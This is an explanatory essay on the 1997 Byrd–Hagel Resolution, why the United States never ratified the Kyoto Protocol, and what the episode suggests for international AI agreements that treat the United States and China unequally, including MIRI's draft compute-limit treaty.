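# The Byrd–Hagel Resolution and Kyoto as a warning for AI treaties that exempt China

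## What the Senate voted for in 1997 and what became of Kyoto

On 25 July 1997, the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd–Hagel Resolution, a statement of opinion on the terms under which the country should join a new international agreement on greenhouse gases. The best-known term was that developing countries, including China, should also take on scheduled commitments. Five months later, in Japan, negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission limits for the industrialised countries but none for China. The United States never ratified it. Some writers on AI governance now cite the episode as a warning that an AI agreement binding the United States more tightly than China would fail in Washington in the same way.

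### The 1992 convention and the Berlin Mandate

The quarrel began with a list of industrialised countries in an annex to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments adopted in May 1992. The countries on the list, known as the Annex I Parties, were the members of the OECD (the club of rich market economies) and the countries of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. The Senate counted 129 countries outside the list and called them the Developing Country Parties. They ranged from Gambia to South Korea and included China, India, Mexico and Brazil.

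Under the convention, the rich countries accepted a voluntary goal of returning their emissions to the 1990 level by 2000. The Senate consented to this with little difficulty. By 1997 most of these countries were clearly going to miss the goal. Senators' estimates of how far the United States would miss it ranged from 10 to 13 percent.

In the spring of 1995 the parties met in Berlin and agreed to negotiate stronger commitments for the years after 2000. Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, also ruled out new commitments for developing countries in the next agreement. A year later, in Geneva, the parties decided that the new commitments should be legally binding, as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations recounted in *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997). The American government backed both steps. Developed countries, which had previously had only a voluntary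 aim, now faced the prospect of binding limits, while developing countries would take on nothing new. According to *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol* (Hovi, Sprinz and Bang, 2010), legislators had asked for assurances against this as early as March 1995, and many senators felt that nobody had listened.

### The operative text

Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, wrote the resolution together. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) expresses the sense of the Senate that the United States should not sign any agreement under the convention, at Kyoto or afterwards, that fails either of two conditions.

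Under the first condition, an agreement may not place new commitments on the Annex I Parties unless it also holds the Developing Country Parties to "new specific scheduled commitments to limit or reduce" their own emissions "within the same compliance period". Much of this wording was later disputed. "Limit or reduce" allows a country to slow the growth of its emissions without cutting them. "Specific" and "scheduled" rule out a general promise to act eventually. The clause does not set the size of the commitments or require them to match the American ones.

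The second condition is that the agreement must not "result in serious harm to the economy of the United States". The resolution does not define "serious harm". People who cite the resolution tend to overlook the "or" between the two conditions. It meant that an agreement placing strict limits on China would still have failed the resolution's test if it seriously harmed the U.S. economy.

A second paragraph said that any agreement sent to the Senate should come with a detailed explanation of the laws and regulations needed to carry it out, and an analysis of its financial costs and other economic effects. This was a pointed request in July 1997, because the Clinton administration had just given up on producing an economic model it had promised for more than a year. Senators were therefore arguing from figures supplied by unions, industry and consultants. Hagel, for example, cited an estimate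 by the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, that the treaty would eliminate 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs.

The resolution had no legal force. It was a sense-of-the-Senate resolution, a formal opinion that the president may ignore. The senators voted four and a half months before negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol, and three months before President Clinton announced what emission target the United States would propose, so they could not have been judging the protocol itself.

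### What the 95 senators meant

The debate took about two hours, and senators brought up China constantly. Byrd said that China would burn 42 percent of the world's coal in 2015, against 16 percent for the United States, and that its coal consumption would rise by 111 percent between 1995 and 2015. Hagel, Trent Lott and several others said that China would pass the United States as the largest emitter by 2015. Frank Murkowski of Alaska attributed the carbon emissions forecast to the government's Energy Information Administration. China's carbon dioxide emissions passed those of the United States in about 2006, roughly nine years earlier than the senators had forecast and before Kyoto's first compliance period began.

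The argument behind these figures was about leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places that the restriction does not cover. If energy became more expensive in Ohio but not in Guangdong, the reasoning went, factories would move, and their emissions would move with them. Hagel quoted a draft study for the Department of Energy on six heavy industries, which predicted that output, jobs and emissions would mainly shift to non-participating countries. Murkowski cited projections from the same line of research at Argonne National Laboratory that steel production would fall by 30 percent and that every primary aluminium plant in the country might close by 2010. These projections depended on assumed policies, and nobody ever tested them, but they explain why many senators saw the two conditions as one, since the exemption for China accounted for a large part of the expected economic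 harm.

Beyond that, the supporters wanted quite different things, as the transcript in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) clearly shows.

Byrd accepted the climate science. He said that he had lived long enough to notice the weather changing, and that the evidence justified action now. He also said that commitments need not be identical. They should depend on a country's level of development, they could start modestly, and the timeframe could be five, seven or ten years. Jeff Bingaman, a Democrat from New Mexico, had not sponsored the resolution because he feared that it would hold the poorest countries to American terms. Byrd assured him on the record that this reading was incorrect, and gave John Chafee, a Republican from Rhode Island, much the same answer. But Byrd insisted that developing countries make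 binding commitments at Kyoto itself, rather than agree to negotiate them later. He said he would join in "stabbing it in the heart" if a treaty came back without those commitments.

John Kerry, the Massachusetts Democrat who managed the other half of the debating time, read the timing clause even more loosely. He thought a developing country that needed two, three, five or more extra years to reach a goal would still be within "the same compliance period" if it had made a binding commitment and was proceeding in good faith. Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut thought rich countries could begin first, as long as the others committed to start before the period ended. Kerry also suggested that nothing in the resolution conflicted with the Berlin Mandate, but he corrected himself after Byrd used his last minutes on the floor to reply that it did conflict and that he had meant it to.

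Lott, the Republican majority leader, read the same words as requiring developing countries to comply with the same regulations, at the same time, in the same treaty. Jon Kyl of Arizona wanted them to require this but feared that they did not. He pointed out that a developing country could accept the American timetable with a target so lax that it changed nothing. Kyl's reading of the text is fair, and closer to Byrd's than to Lott's.

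Some senators wanted no treaty at all. James Inhofe of Oklahoma announced that he would vote for the resolution and oppose the treaty regardless. Hagel opened the debate by calling the need for a treaty "questionable", and argued that scientists had not established that there was a problem to solve. Kerry aptly called the sponsors a "strange hybrid". Byrd and Hagel disagreed about both whether the climate was in danger and what remedies to consider. Byrd thought that emissions trading, in which a country can buy reductions made elsewhere, was worth exploring, while Hagel opposed it in any form.

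The unanimous vote is good evidence that in 1997 hardly any senator would defend an agreement that required nothing new of China, but we can infer little from it about what the Senate would have accepted instead. Byrd, Kerry and Lieberman had all said that something like a modest, binding commitment by China to slow the growth of its emissions would satisfy the first condition. Lott had not, and Inhofe would have voted no anyway. We can only guess how the other senators would have voted if China had made such a commitment at Kyoto.

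### Two-thirds of the Senate

The guess matters because of the size of the majority that a treaty needs. Under the Constitution the president makes treaties with the advice and consent of the Senate, provided that two-thirds of the senators present concur. With all 100 present, 67 must approve and 34 can block. (Absences lower both numbers: with 95 present, 64 would be enough to approve and 32 to block.)

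Byrd–Hagel had 65 sponsors, counting Byrd and Hagel themselves, nearly double the number of senators needed to block a treaty. Five senators missed the vote: Richard Bryan, Dianne Feinstein, Rod Grams, Tom Harkin and Harry Reid. Even if all five had favoured Kyoto, a generous assumption because Bryan, Grams and Reid were sponsors, the treaty would still have needed votes from 62 of the 95 senators who voted for the resolution. If all 35 senators who had not sponsored the resolution had voted for Kyoto, the president would still have needed 32 of the 65 sponsors.

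Hovi and colleagues say that ratification would have required changing the minds of at least 67 senators. That minimum is slightly too high, because it ignores the five senators who missed the 1997 vote. "Changing minds" also describes some senators better than others. Kerry and Lieberman already thought a climate treaty was a good idea, though each had said that developing countries must be part of it. The figure is also based on the Senate of 1997, and two elections changed the membership before the question closed. Even with these corrections, 67 votes would have been hard to get.

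### From Clinton's October speech to Bush's letter

On 22 October 1997 Clinton set out the American position in a speech at the National Geographic Society, reprinted the next day in the Congressional Record (1997). The United States would propose a binding target of returning to 1990 emission levels between 2008 and 2012, with reductions below that level in the following five years. It would also press for emissions trading and for credits for firms that cut emissions abroad. It would not take on binding obligations "unless key developing nations meaningfully participate in this effort".

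That last phrase is looser than the resolution in every respect. It covers only "key" nations instead of the Developing Country Parties in general, replaces specific scheduled commitments with meaningful participation, and drops the common compliance period. Kerry nevertheless told the Senate that Clinton was completely within the framework of Byrd–Hagel. He relied on the words "or other agreement" in the resolution, which he read as allowing developing countries to make their commitments in a separate instrument.

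Hagel replied the same day that the position fell "woefully short on all counts" (Congressional Record, 1997). He cited the American negotiator, Mark Hambley, who had said in Bonn that week that the United States proposal was fully consistent with the Berlin Mandate because it placed no new substantive commitments on developing countries for the time being. Those commitments would come after Kyoto, which was the sequence Byrd had ruled out in July.

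The Kyoto negotiations ended on 11 December 1997. The United States accepted a target of 7 percent below 1990 levels for 2008–2012, which was stricter than Clinton's October proposal. The administration maintained that technical provisions brought the real figure to about 3 percent, but it had not yet published the calculation. American negotiators won the trading provisions they wanted but got no binding limits from developing countries.

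In a speech on 29 January 1998, printed in the Congressional Record (1998), Byrd reported that China had answered calls for binding commitments with an unambiguous "no", and he concluded that the protocol met neither of the Senate's standards. It plainly failed the first. His argument on the second was more cautious than his conclusion. He said that nobody yet understood what the agreement would cost, so nobody could rule out serious damage. He saw "virtually no chance" of a two-thirds vote and believed that Clinton agreed. Yet he praised the negotiators and treated Kyoto as the first part of unfinished work. Rather than ask the president to abandon the protocol, he asked the administration to bring the main developing-country emitters into binding commitments for the same 2008–2012 period. Each country's limits could suit its own circumstances and come in gradually.

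The administration promoted voluntary targets in meetings with several developing countries, including China, but without results for most of 1998. That November, at the next UN climate conference in Buenos Aires, President Carlos Menem announced that Argentina would voluntarily accept a binding target. The United States signed the protocol within 24 hours, as Hovi and colleagues recount. Kazakhstan had also made a pledge, according to Lobe (1998), in *U.S. Signs Protocol on Greenhouse Gases*. These were real departures from the Berlin line, but senators had not been worrying about either country in July 1997.

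The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol on 12 November 1998, even though 95 senators had advised against signing an agreement of this kind. Their sense-of-the-Senate resolution could not prevent it. In a statement that day, the White House (1998) stressed that signing imposed no obligations and repeated that Clinton would not send the protocol to the Senate until the most important developing countries were taking a meaningful part. In a companion statement, the White House (1998) called Kyoto "a work in progress". Scholars still disagree about why the administration agreed to a text that it had so little hope of getting through the Senate. It had still not submitted the protocol when Clinton left office in January 2001.

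George W. Bush announced his opposition to the Kyoto Protocol on 13 March 2001, in identical letters to Hagel and three other Republican senators. In *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol*, Bush (2001) wrote that he opposed it because it exempted 80 percent of the world, "including major population centers such as China and India", and would seriously harm the American economy. These objections match the two conditions of Byrd–Hagel, in the same order. In the same letter, he also rejected mandatory limits on carbon dioxide from American power plants, citing energy shortages and electricity prices, so his opposition to emission limits extended beyond the treaty that exempted China.

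Bush also wrote that the 95–0 vote showed "a clear consensus" that Kyoto was unfair and ineffective. The senators had voted before Kyoto existed, some of them hoping for a better treaty, and the Senate never voted on the protocol itself.

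## Whether China's exemption was the reason the United States stayed out

The Kyoto negotiators had known for five months what the Senate wanted, but still produced a treaty that did not meet the first condition of Byrd–Hagel. Political scientists find this puzzling because an influential theory of international bargaining implies that governments will not conclude a treaty that one of the main parties cannot ratify.

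China's exemption was almost certainly enough to keep Kyoto from getting a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Cost was a separate obstacle, and much of the evidence suggests that it would have blocked the treaty even without the exemption.

### Two-level games

The political scientist Robert Putnam set out the theory in 1988, in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*. He describes leaders as playing two games at once. They bargain with other governments over a text, and they have to get that text past legislators and interest groups at home. A country's win-set is all the international agreements that its domestic institutions would approve. A treaty can succeed only if it lies in every party's win-set.

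Suppose a legislature of nine members is voting on a treaty to cut emissions. The most reluctant member will accept a cut of at most 1 percent, the next 2 percent, and so on up to the keenest, who will accept 9 percent. Under simple majority rule, the largest cut that can pass is 5 percent, which five members will accept. If ratification requires two-thirds, or six votes, the limit falls to 4 percent. If the other country's parliament will reject anything below 5 percent, a 5 percent cut is the only one that can pass in both countries under majority rule. Under the two-thirds rule, no cut can pass in both, and a treaty signed at 5 percent would fall one vote short. Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for a government's failure to keep a bargain because it cannot get it ratified at home.

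A small win-set can also help a country's negotiators. If the other parliament would settle for anything from 2 percent upwards, the first country's negotiators can truthfully say that 4 percent is the most their legislature will accept. In 2003 remarks that Hovi and colleagues quote, Byrd described the resolution in much this way, as an effort to strengthen the administration's hand in the talks. But foreign negotiators cannot easily tell a real limit from a bluff.

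### What the negotiators remembered

Hovi and colleagues interviewed 26 people (nine Germans, eight Norwegians and nine Americans) who had taken part in the climate negotiations or observed them. They first asked an open question about why the United States had stayed out, then read three explanations aloud and asked for comments. Each explanation drops one assumption of the theory.

One possibility is that other delegations thought the Senate was bluffing, so they misjudged which agreements the United States could ratify. Several interviewees remembered something like this. A German said most delegations had wrongly believed the president could override the Senate if he really wanted to. Another interviewee recalled that people generally saw Byrd–Hagel as "just another resolution", of the kind that parliaments pass and governments ignore. But others found it hard to believe that experienced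 delegations had not understood the problem, and an American pointed out that relations between Congress and the White House were too bad for them to have coordinated a bluff.

Another possibility is that the Europeans preferred a stronger treaty without the United States to a weaker one with it, and expected the Americans to join later. Interviewees gave this explanation the least support, and only the Germans gave it much. The Germans had needed a treaty that they could defend to voters who wanted ambitious climate action. The protocol could also enter into force without the Americans, since it required ratification by 55 countries, including Annex I Parties that accounted for 55 percent of that group's carbon emissions. Most interviewees were sceptical with good reason, because the Europeans had conceded a great deal on emissions trading to keep the United States in. Few people at Kyoto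 thought that the treaty would be worth much, or even survive, without American participation.

The explanation with the most support, and also the most disputed, was that the Clinton administration had already given up on the Senate and wanted a treaty that would make it look climate-friendly. The American delegation held out for a target equal to 1990 emissions until Vice President Al Gore arrived in Kyoto and told it to be more flexible, and it ended up with a 7 percent cut. One American interviewee said that the administration had "no strategy to move the Kyoto Protocol through the Senate". Others thought this account unfair, saying that Clinton and Gore cared about the problem, set up a White House task force to win over industry and the public, and kept looking for a version that the Senate could ratify. Another objection is that if the plan was to blame Republicans, the obvious move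 was to submit the treaty and make them vote it down.

German and American interviewees leaned towards this last explanation, and the Norwegians towards the bluff. If the administration had given up, the American failure to ratify was hardly an involuntary defection.

Interviews like these are decent evidence of how the delegations saw one another, but much weaker evidence of what Clinton intended. Most took place in 2008, more than ten years after Kyoto and after Gore had won the Nobel Peace Prize. Many of the interviewees had reputations to protect, and none of them came from a developing country. More importantly for the question here, all three explanations rest on the assumption that the Senate would have refused to ratify the treaty. They concern why negotiators wrote such a treaty, not which part of it the senators could not accept.

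### Costs that China could not have removed

The resolution's separate condition on economic harm reflected worries about more than China. At a hearing in June 1997, Senator Paul Sarbanes of Maryland asked a panel of witnesses how much of their opposition came from the exemption. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations printed their answers with its report on the resolution.

Richard Trumka of the AFL-CIO said the exemption was a significant concern, but that a carbon tax would put American workers at a disadvantage even if their competitors also faced fair requirements. He worried that a short timetable would make the damage worse. Bryce Neidig, a Nebraska farmer who spoke for the American Farm Bureau Federation, feared competition from Argentina, but said the rules would significantly reduce farmers' ability to produce food "even if it were across the board". Kevin Fay, who represented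 a coalition of companies, wrote that a treaty with a schedule for developing countries but no emissions trading or similar flexibility would be "just as unacceptable" as one with targets alone.

Pricing carbon would have raised Americans' fuel costs whether or not China had a target. By Trumka's figures, a price of $100 per ton of carbon would add 26 cents to a gallon of gasoline and $52 to a ton of coal. Neidig's farm used about 2,600 gallons of gasoline, 3,800 of diesel and 17,000 of propane a year, and his fuel would have cost more whatever China did. The point is even stronger for coal, because its main rival was American natural gas and a Chinese target would not have brought back the customers it lost. In the economic model that the administration used, lower demand for coal accounted for 57 percent of the emission cuts by 2010.

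The Farm Bureau had already helped to defeat an energy tax that was not part of any treaty. Clinton proposed this BTU tax, named after a unit of heat, in 1993, and the House passed it, but the Senate dropped it. Neidig told the committee that farmers feared the climate treaty would bring the tax back under another name.

These witnesses had strong reasons to emphasize costs, but they also wanted developing countries included, which would have made the treaty cheaper. David Montgomery, an economist at the consultancy Charles River Associates, estimated that more flexible timing and the full inclusion of developing countries could together cut the global cost of a given reduction by as much as 90 percent. The complaints about cost and about the exemption therefore overlapped, but the coal and farm testimony shows that some of the cost, and much of the opposition, would have remained even if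 developing countries had been included.

Senate approval would not have been enough either. Most environmental treaties also need enabling legislation, the domestic law that carries out a treaty's obligations, which both houses of Congress must pass. Bang, Hovi and Sprinz (2012), in *US presidents and the failure to ratify multilateral environmental agreements*, argue that many treaties stall at this stage. A bill needs a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the practice of blocking a measure by prolonging debate. Party loyalty helps little when the costs fall on particular states. The researchers expect a senator from Wyoming or Ohio to oppose carbon pricing regardless of party.

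Bang and colleagues count 11 major environmental agreements that presidents signed between 1989 and 2011 but the United States had not ratified. Seven had stalled in the Senate, and presidents had never submitted the other four, including Kyoto. (Their table of pending treaties, based on a State Department list from May 2012, has nine agreements from 1990 or later before the Senate, plus the same four.) Before 1990, American environmental law was often ahead of other countries', so treaties tended to require little new legislation. Afterwards, they more often required laws that Congress did not want to pass.

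The Stockholm Convention of 2001, one of the 11, restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, and it binds developing countries, including China. The Senate had still not approved it by 2012, because Congress would not amend the laws on pesticides and industrial chemicals. Congress was reluctant to give the Environmental Protection Agency new powers over American companies.

The count alone is weaker evidence. It leaves out the number of agreements that succeeded over the same years, and each failed treaty had its own opponents. But it does show that Kyoto's fate was fairly ordinary for environmental treaties of its time, including ones that nobody attacked for exempting China.

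### The ozone treaties

The Senate has also approved treaties that were easier on China than on the United States. It approved the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, by 83 votes to 0 on 14 March 1988, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*. The protocol gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply. The parties kept a similar gap when they restricted further chemicals, giving rich countries until 2020 to phase out the refrigerants known as HCFCs and developing countries until 2030. China did not join the protocol until 1991.

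This was tolerable partly because the treaty affected a small group of chemicals, and the American companies that made them expected to sell the substitutes. The costs were also tiny compared with those of an energy treaty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cites an official estimate that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits worth more than $3.5 trillion, largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By the same estimate, the benefits to the United States would have far exceeded its costs even if it had acted alone.

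The protocol also dealt with leakage by requiring its parties to ban imports of the restricted chemicals from countries outside the treaty, so a manufacturer could not move to one of those countries and sell back into the American market. The United States also would not be bound until enough other countries were. When President Reagan signed the ratification, he noted that the protocol needed at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption to enter into force (Reagan Library, 1988).

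The Montreal Protocol is an imperfect counterexample to the claim that China's exemption kept the United States out of Kyoto. Developing countries that joined Montreal accepted limits with set dates, which is roughly what Byrd wanted from them in 1997 and what Kyoto lacked. Montreal shows that the Senate could accept a long delay for developing countries when the treaty was cheap and backed by trade measures, but not that it would have accepted a permanent exemption.

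A later vote is better evidence, because by then senators were paying close attention to China. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs, refrigerants that strongly warm the climate. Rich countries had to start cutting in 2019, while China only had to freeze its consumption in 2024. On 21 September 2022 the Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *US ratifies global phase out of HFCs*. The same day, senators voted 96 to 0 for a provision directing the State Department to seek an end to China's status as a developing country under the protocol. They objected to China's treatment as unanimously as they had in 1997, but more than two-thirds of them approved the treaty without waiting for China's status to change.

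Here too the costs were manageable. American manufacturers supported the amendment because they were already making the replacements. In December 2020, before the treaty came to a vote, Congress had passed the enabling legislation to phase down HFCs.

### Paris

The Paris Agreement of 2015 removed the exemption, at least in form. Every party, including China, has to submit a pledge on emissions. But each country chooses its own pledge, and the agreement does not legally require countries to meet them. The United States joined in 2016 without a Senate vote.

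President Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement during his first term, and President Biden brought it back on 19 February 2021, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. Trump began a second withdrawal in January 2025. It took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' depositary notice, *United States of America* (2025).

Complaints about China continued after the Paris Agreement required it to make a pledge. When Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the agreement in June 2017, he said that China would be able to increase its emissions for another 13 years. Someone who believes China's exemption kept the United States out of Kyoto could reply that Paris treated the two countries equally only on paper, because Chinese emissions were still allowed to grow and a voluntary target falls well short of the binding commitment that Byrd–Hagel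 demanded.

That reply is somewhat persuasive, but it does not explain the timing. The agreement's rules for China were the same when the United States left, returned and left again, while the party in the White House had changed each time. Unequal burdens are an even weaker explanation for the withdrawal from the 1992 convention, which sets no binding emission limit for any country. The administration announced that withdrawal on 7 January 2026 and gave formal notice on 27 February. The United Nations' notice, *United States of America* (2026), gives 27 February 2027 as the date it takes effect, so in December 2026 the United States is still a party to the convention.

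The United States may not stay outside the Paris Agreement for long. The administration sent no official delegation to the UN climate conference in Turkey in November 2026, the second it had missed. Volcovici (2026) reports in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* that visiting American lawmakers and governors, encouraged by the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections, promised that the country would return to the agreement "with humility".

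The Senate never voted on Paris, so this history is not direct evidence of what 67 senators would accept. It does suggest that giving China a formal obligation is not enough to keep the United States in an agreement when one of the two major American political parties opposes the policy.

### Free-riding or conflict at home

The disagreement about Kyoto is part of a wider one about climate politics. On the traditional view, the main obstacle is free-riding. Every country benefits from lower emissions wherever the cuts happen, so each is tempted to leave the cutting to others. If voters resent free-riders, they should be less willing to support a treaty that exempts a large emitter.

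Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve tested something close to this in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013). They asked about 8,500 people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to choose between pairs of imaginary climate agreements, varying the features at random to measure how much each one mattered. Support rose when more countries participated, when costs were lower and when countries divided the costs according to a familiar principle of fairness. People also liked small penalties for countries that missed their targets.

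A year later, Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz reached what seems to be the opposite result in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*. In surveys from the United States and 25 other countries, they found little enthusiasm for cutting fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same. But people were willing to punish polluters in other ways, with economic sanctions or public criticism, especially if the polluter was breaking a treaty.

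The two findings are compatible, because people can prefer a treaty with more members and still want their own country to act when others will not. Later experiments have not settled which tendency matters more. Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer reported in 2019 that Americans and Chinese did not turn against the Paris Agreement when they learned that other countries might miss their pledges. Bechtel, Scheve and Elisabeth van Lieshout found in 2022 that costly climate policies were more popular when other countries adopted them too. All these findings come from surveys, in which no coal company or union was campaigning against the treaty, so the respondents faced quite different pressures from a West Virginia senator in 1997.

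In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that the traditional view is mostly wrong. They say the evidence for free-riding is surprisingly weak, and that governments adopt climate policies or fail to adopt them largely regardless of what other countries do. In their view, distributive conflict decides the matter, meaning the fight inside each country between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose. The events after Bush rejected Kyoto fit this well. Even without the largest emitter, the Europeans worked hard to bring in Russia, to the surprise of some of the negotiators whom Hovi and colleagues interviewed, and the protocol entered into force in 2005.

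Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in 2023 that a country can act regardless of what others do and still be free-riding. Suppose that ten identical countries each gain *b* from every ton of emissions that any of them cuts, and that cutting *q* tons costs a country ½*kq*². A country acting only in its own interest cuts until the cost of another ton reaches *b*, which happens at *q* = *b*/*k*, whatever the other nine do. If all ten acted in their common interest, each would cut 10*b*/*k*. A country that cuts only *b*/*k* is therefore free-riding, because it cuts a tenth of what the common interest requires.

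This is a good reply to the claim that unilateral action disproves free-riding, but it does less to show that free-riding explains any particular refusal. The two accounts are very hard to separate in the case of Kyoto. An aluminium plant in Ohio would have lost from higher energy prices, and lost more if Chinese plants did not have to pay them. Its owners, workers and senators therefore had reason to complain about China under either account. Senate votes on a cheap treaty that favoured China and an expensive one that did not would help tell the accounts apart. The Senate approved cheap treaties that favoured China in 1988 and 2022, but it has never voted on an expensive climate treaty that bound China.

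## How China's place in AI compares with its place in the climate talks

In *After Paris*, an essay published a week after an international AI summit in Paris, Perlo (2025) argues that governments planning an AI agreement should study how Kyoto went wrong. In Perlo's account, Kyoto's negotiators were too optimistic about what American politicians would ratify. They exempted China, and politicians in Washington saw that China could keep fuelling its growth with coal while American companies worked under an emissions cap.

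That is a fair reading of the Senate's position, although the Senate might have opposed the treaty over its cost even without China's exemption. It fits less well with the rest of the essay. Perlo also urges governments to copy the climate negotiators of 1995, who set out to write binding commitments years before scientists had reached a strong consensus. Those same negotiators exempted China in the Berlin Mandate. Anyone who wants AI talks to start quickly should therefore pay attention to which countries the opening mandate exempts.

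Perlo concedes two differences between the cases. The dispute over whether China is a developing country never raised the national-security fears that AI does. And a few countries, mainly the United States and China, hold most of the computing power that advanced AI needs, whereas India, Russia and Brazil all matter to the climate. An AI agreement could therefore begin with far fewer governments than a climate treaty, perhaps only two. But it would be harder to reach, because it would need both countries and both have to think about war as well as trade. Senators worried in 1997 that aluminium plants would move to China, and today they would also ask whether an agreement could help China overtake the American military.

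The Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* draws a different lesson from the climate talks. It suggests that Kyoto's strict, collectively negotiated targets put the United States off, and that Paris attracted more countries by letting each choose its own target. It also suggests that the United States and China have even less will to regulate themselves on AI than they had on climate, since many Americans fear that regulation would give Chinese firms a "leg up".

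*Notes from the other existential risk* argues that people in the climate field were mostly wrong about China. They long saw it as a wrecker because it refused binding targets and helped bring down the Copenhagen summit. But China now makes over 80 percent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. This is a good reason not to predict a country's conduct from its negotiating position. It is less encouraging for AI, though, because China could profit from selling solar panels, while profit in AI comes largely from building more capable systems.

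### How an AI agreement could be unequal

Few people, if any, propose exempting China from an AI treaty. But even without an exemption, a treaty can be unequal if its obligations, coverage or practical effects weigh more on one party than on its rival.

A formal exemption would resemble Kyoto, limiting American companies while limiting Chinese companies later or not at all. The Harvard International Review reports a fear that limits on AI would stop less-developed countries from catching up. This is the nearest thing to an argument for an exemption, but it mostly concerns countries without much of an AI industry. The United States could create the same effect without a treaty by restricting only its own companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused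 alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

China could also be absent from an agreement altogether, as it is from the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The Council, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on making AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and the European Union. The United States signed in September 2024, but as of October 2026 only the European Union had ratified the convention. At least four more signatories must ratify it before it enters into force, because it requires five ratifications, including at least three from Council member states.

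According to the Harvard International Review, some scholars think China has stayed out of the convention because it would rather write global rules than sign Western ones. China's absence matters little to its competition with the United States, because an American company would lose hardly any ground to a Chinese one by obeying the convention. The convention does not limit how capable an AI system may be, and critics complain about its exceptions for private and military activities.

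Equal rules also produce an unequal agreement if only one side follows them. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that American courts would hold American companies to the treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. Byrd–Hagel did not deal with this problem, because a treaty that China signed and then ignored could have met the resolution's first condition.

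The same limit can still affect the United States and China unequally, depending on where negotiators set it. If they cap AI systems at the level of the best American one, American companies have to stop there while Chinese companies can keep advancing until they catch up. If the cap is below what both countries have already built, and both may keep their existing systems, the United States keeps its lead.

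### The terms for China in one draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement that shows how this could work. MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until it can be done safely.

The limits are the same for the United States and China. Nobody may train a new AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times that many. A company that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. Within 120 days, both countries must move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities open to inspection. The two countries make up the initial governing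 council, and each can veto its decisions.

This would satisfy even Trent Lott's strict reading of Byrd–Hagel. It also treats countries that do not join far more harshly than Kyoto did. They may not own or operate large clusters of AI chips, and if they try to build superintelligence, they face sanctions and, as a last resort, military attack.

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". It would give up the lead that American companies expect to build, but less clearly the one they have, because existing models could stay in use and the Americans would keep the better ones. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the draft also restricts research into more efficient AI chips and ways of making them, an area where China is far behind. With some justification, an American senator could complain that the treaty gives up an advantage, and a Chinese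 official that it keeps China in second place permanently.

### China's grounds for special treatment

In the 1990s China had a serious case for an exemption. It was poor, its emissions per person were a small fraction of America's, and the industrialised countries had produced most of the carbon dioxide that people had added to the air. In *Reconstructing Climate Policy*, the economist ZhongXiang Zhang (2003) wrote that China and India regarded their own emissions as "survival emissions" and those of rich countries as "luxury emissions", and thought it unfair to accept caps before the rich countries had clearly taken the lead in cutting.

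China refused even to discuss a cap, although many economic studies had found that it would profit from one by cutting emissions cheaply and selling its spare permits abroad. Zhang explains that Chinese officials saw a cap as a question of fairness, which the studies left out. The officials also wanted to keep the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries, united. And they worried about being locked into a cap, because nobody had agreed on rules for setting targets after Kyoto's first period.

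Most of the case for exempting China from climate limits applies poorly to AI. It is hard to describe training one of the world's most capable models as a matter of survival. The argument from history is also weaker, because past carbon dioxide emissions stay in the air and use up a budget that all countries share, while the main danger from AI comes from systems that nobody has built yet. China could still say that American companies started the race, but their old models do not reduce the room left for Chinese ones.

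The worry about lock-in also applies strongly to AI. A country that accepts a limit while it is behind may stay behind, and a Chinese negotiator would have good reason to raise this objection to a treaty like MIRI's.

The argument has also changed because China is already the United States' nearest rival in AI, whereas senators in 1997 were looking ahead to a time when it would be the largest emitter. The six-month estimate dates from 2025, and in late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. Dodge and Hochberg judge that China is behind in general-purpose models and in the hardware that runs them. That hardware depends on very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, builds.

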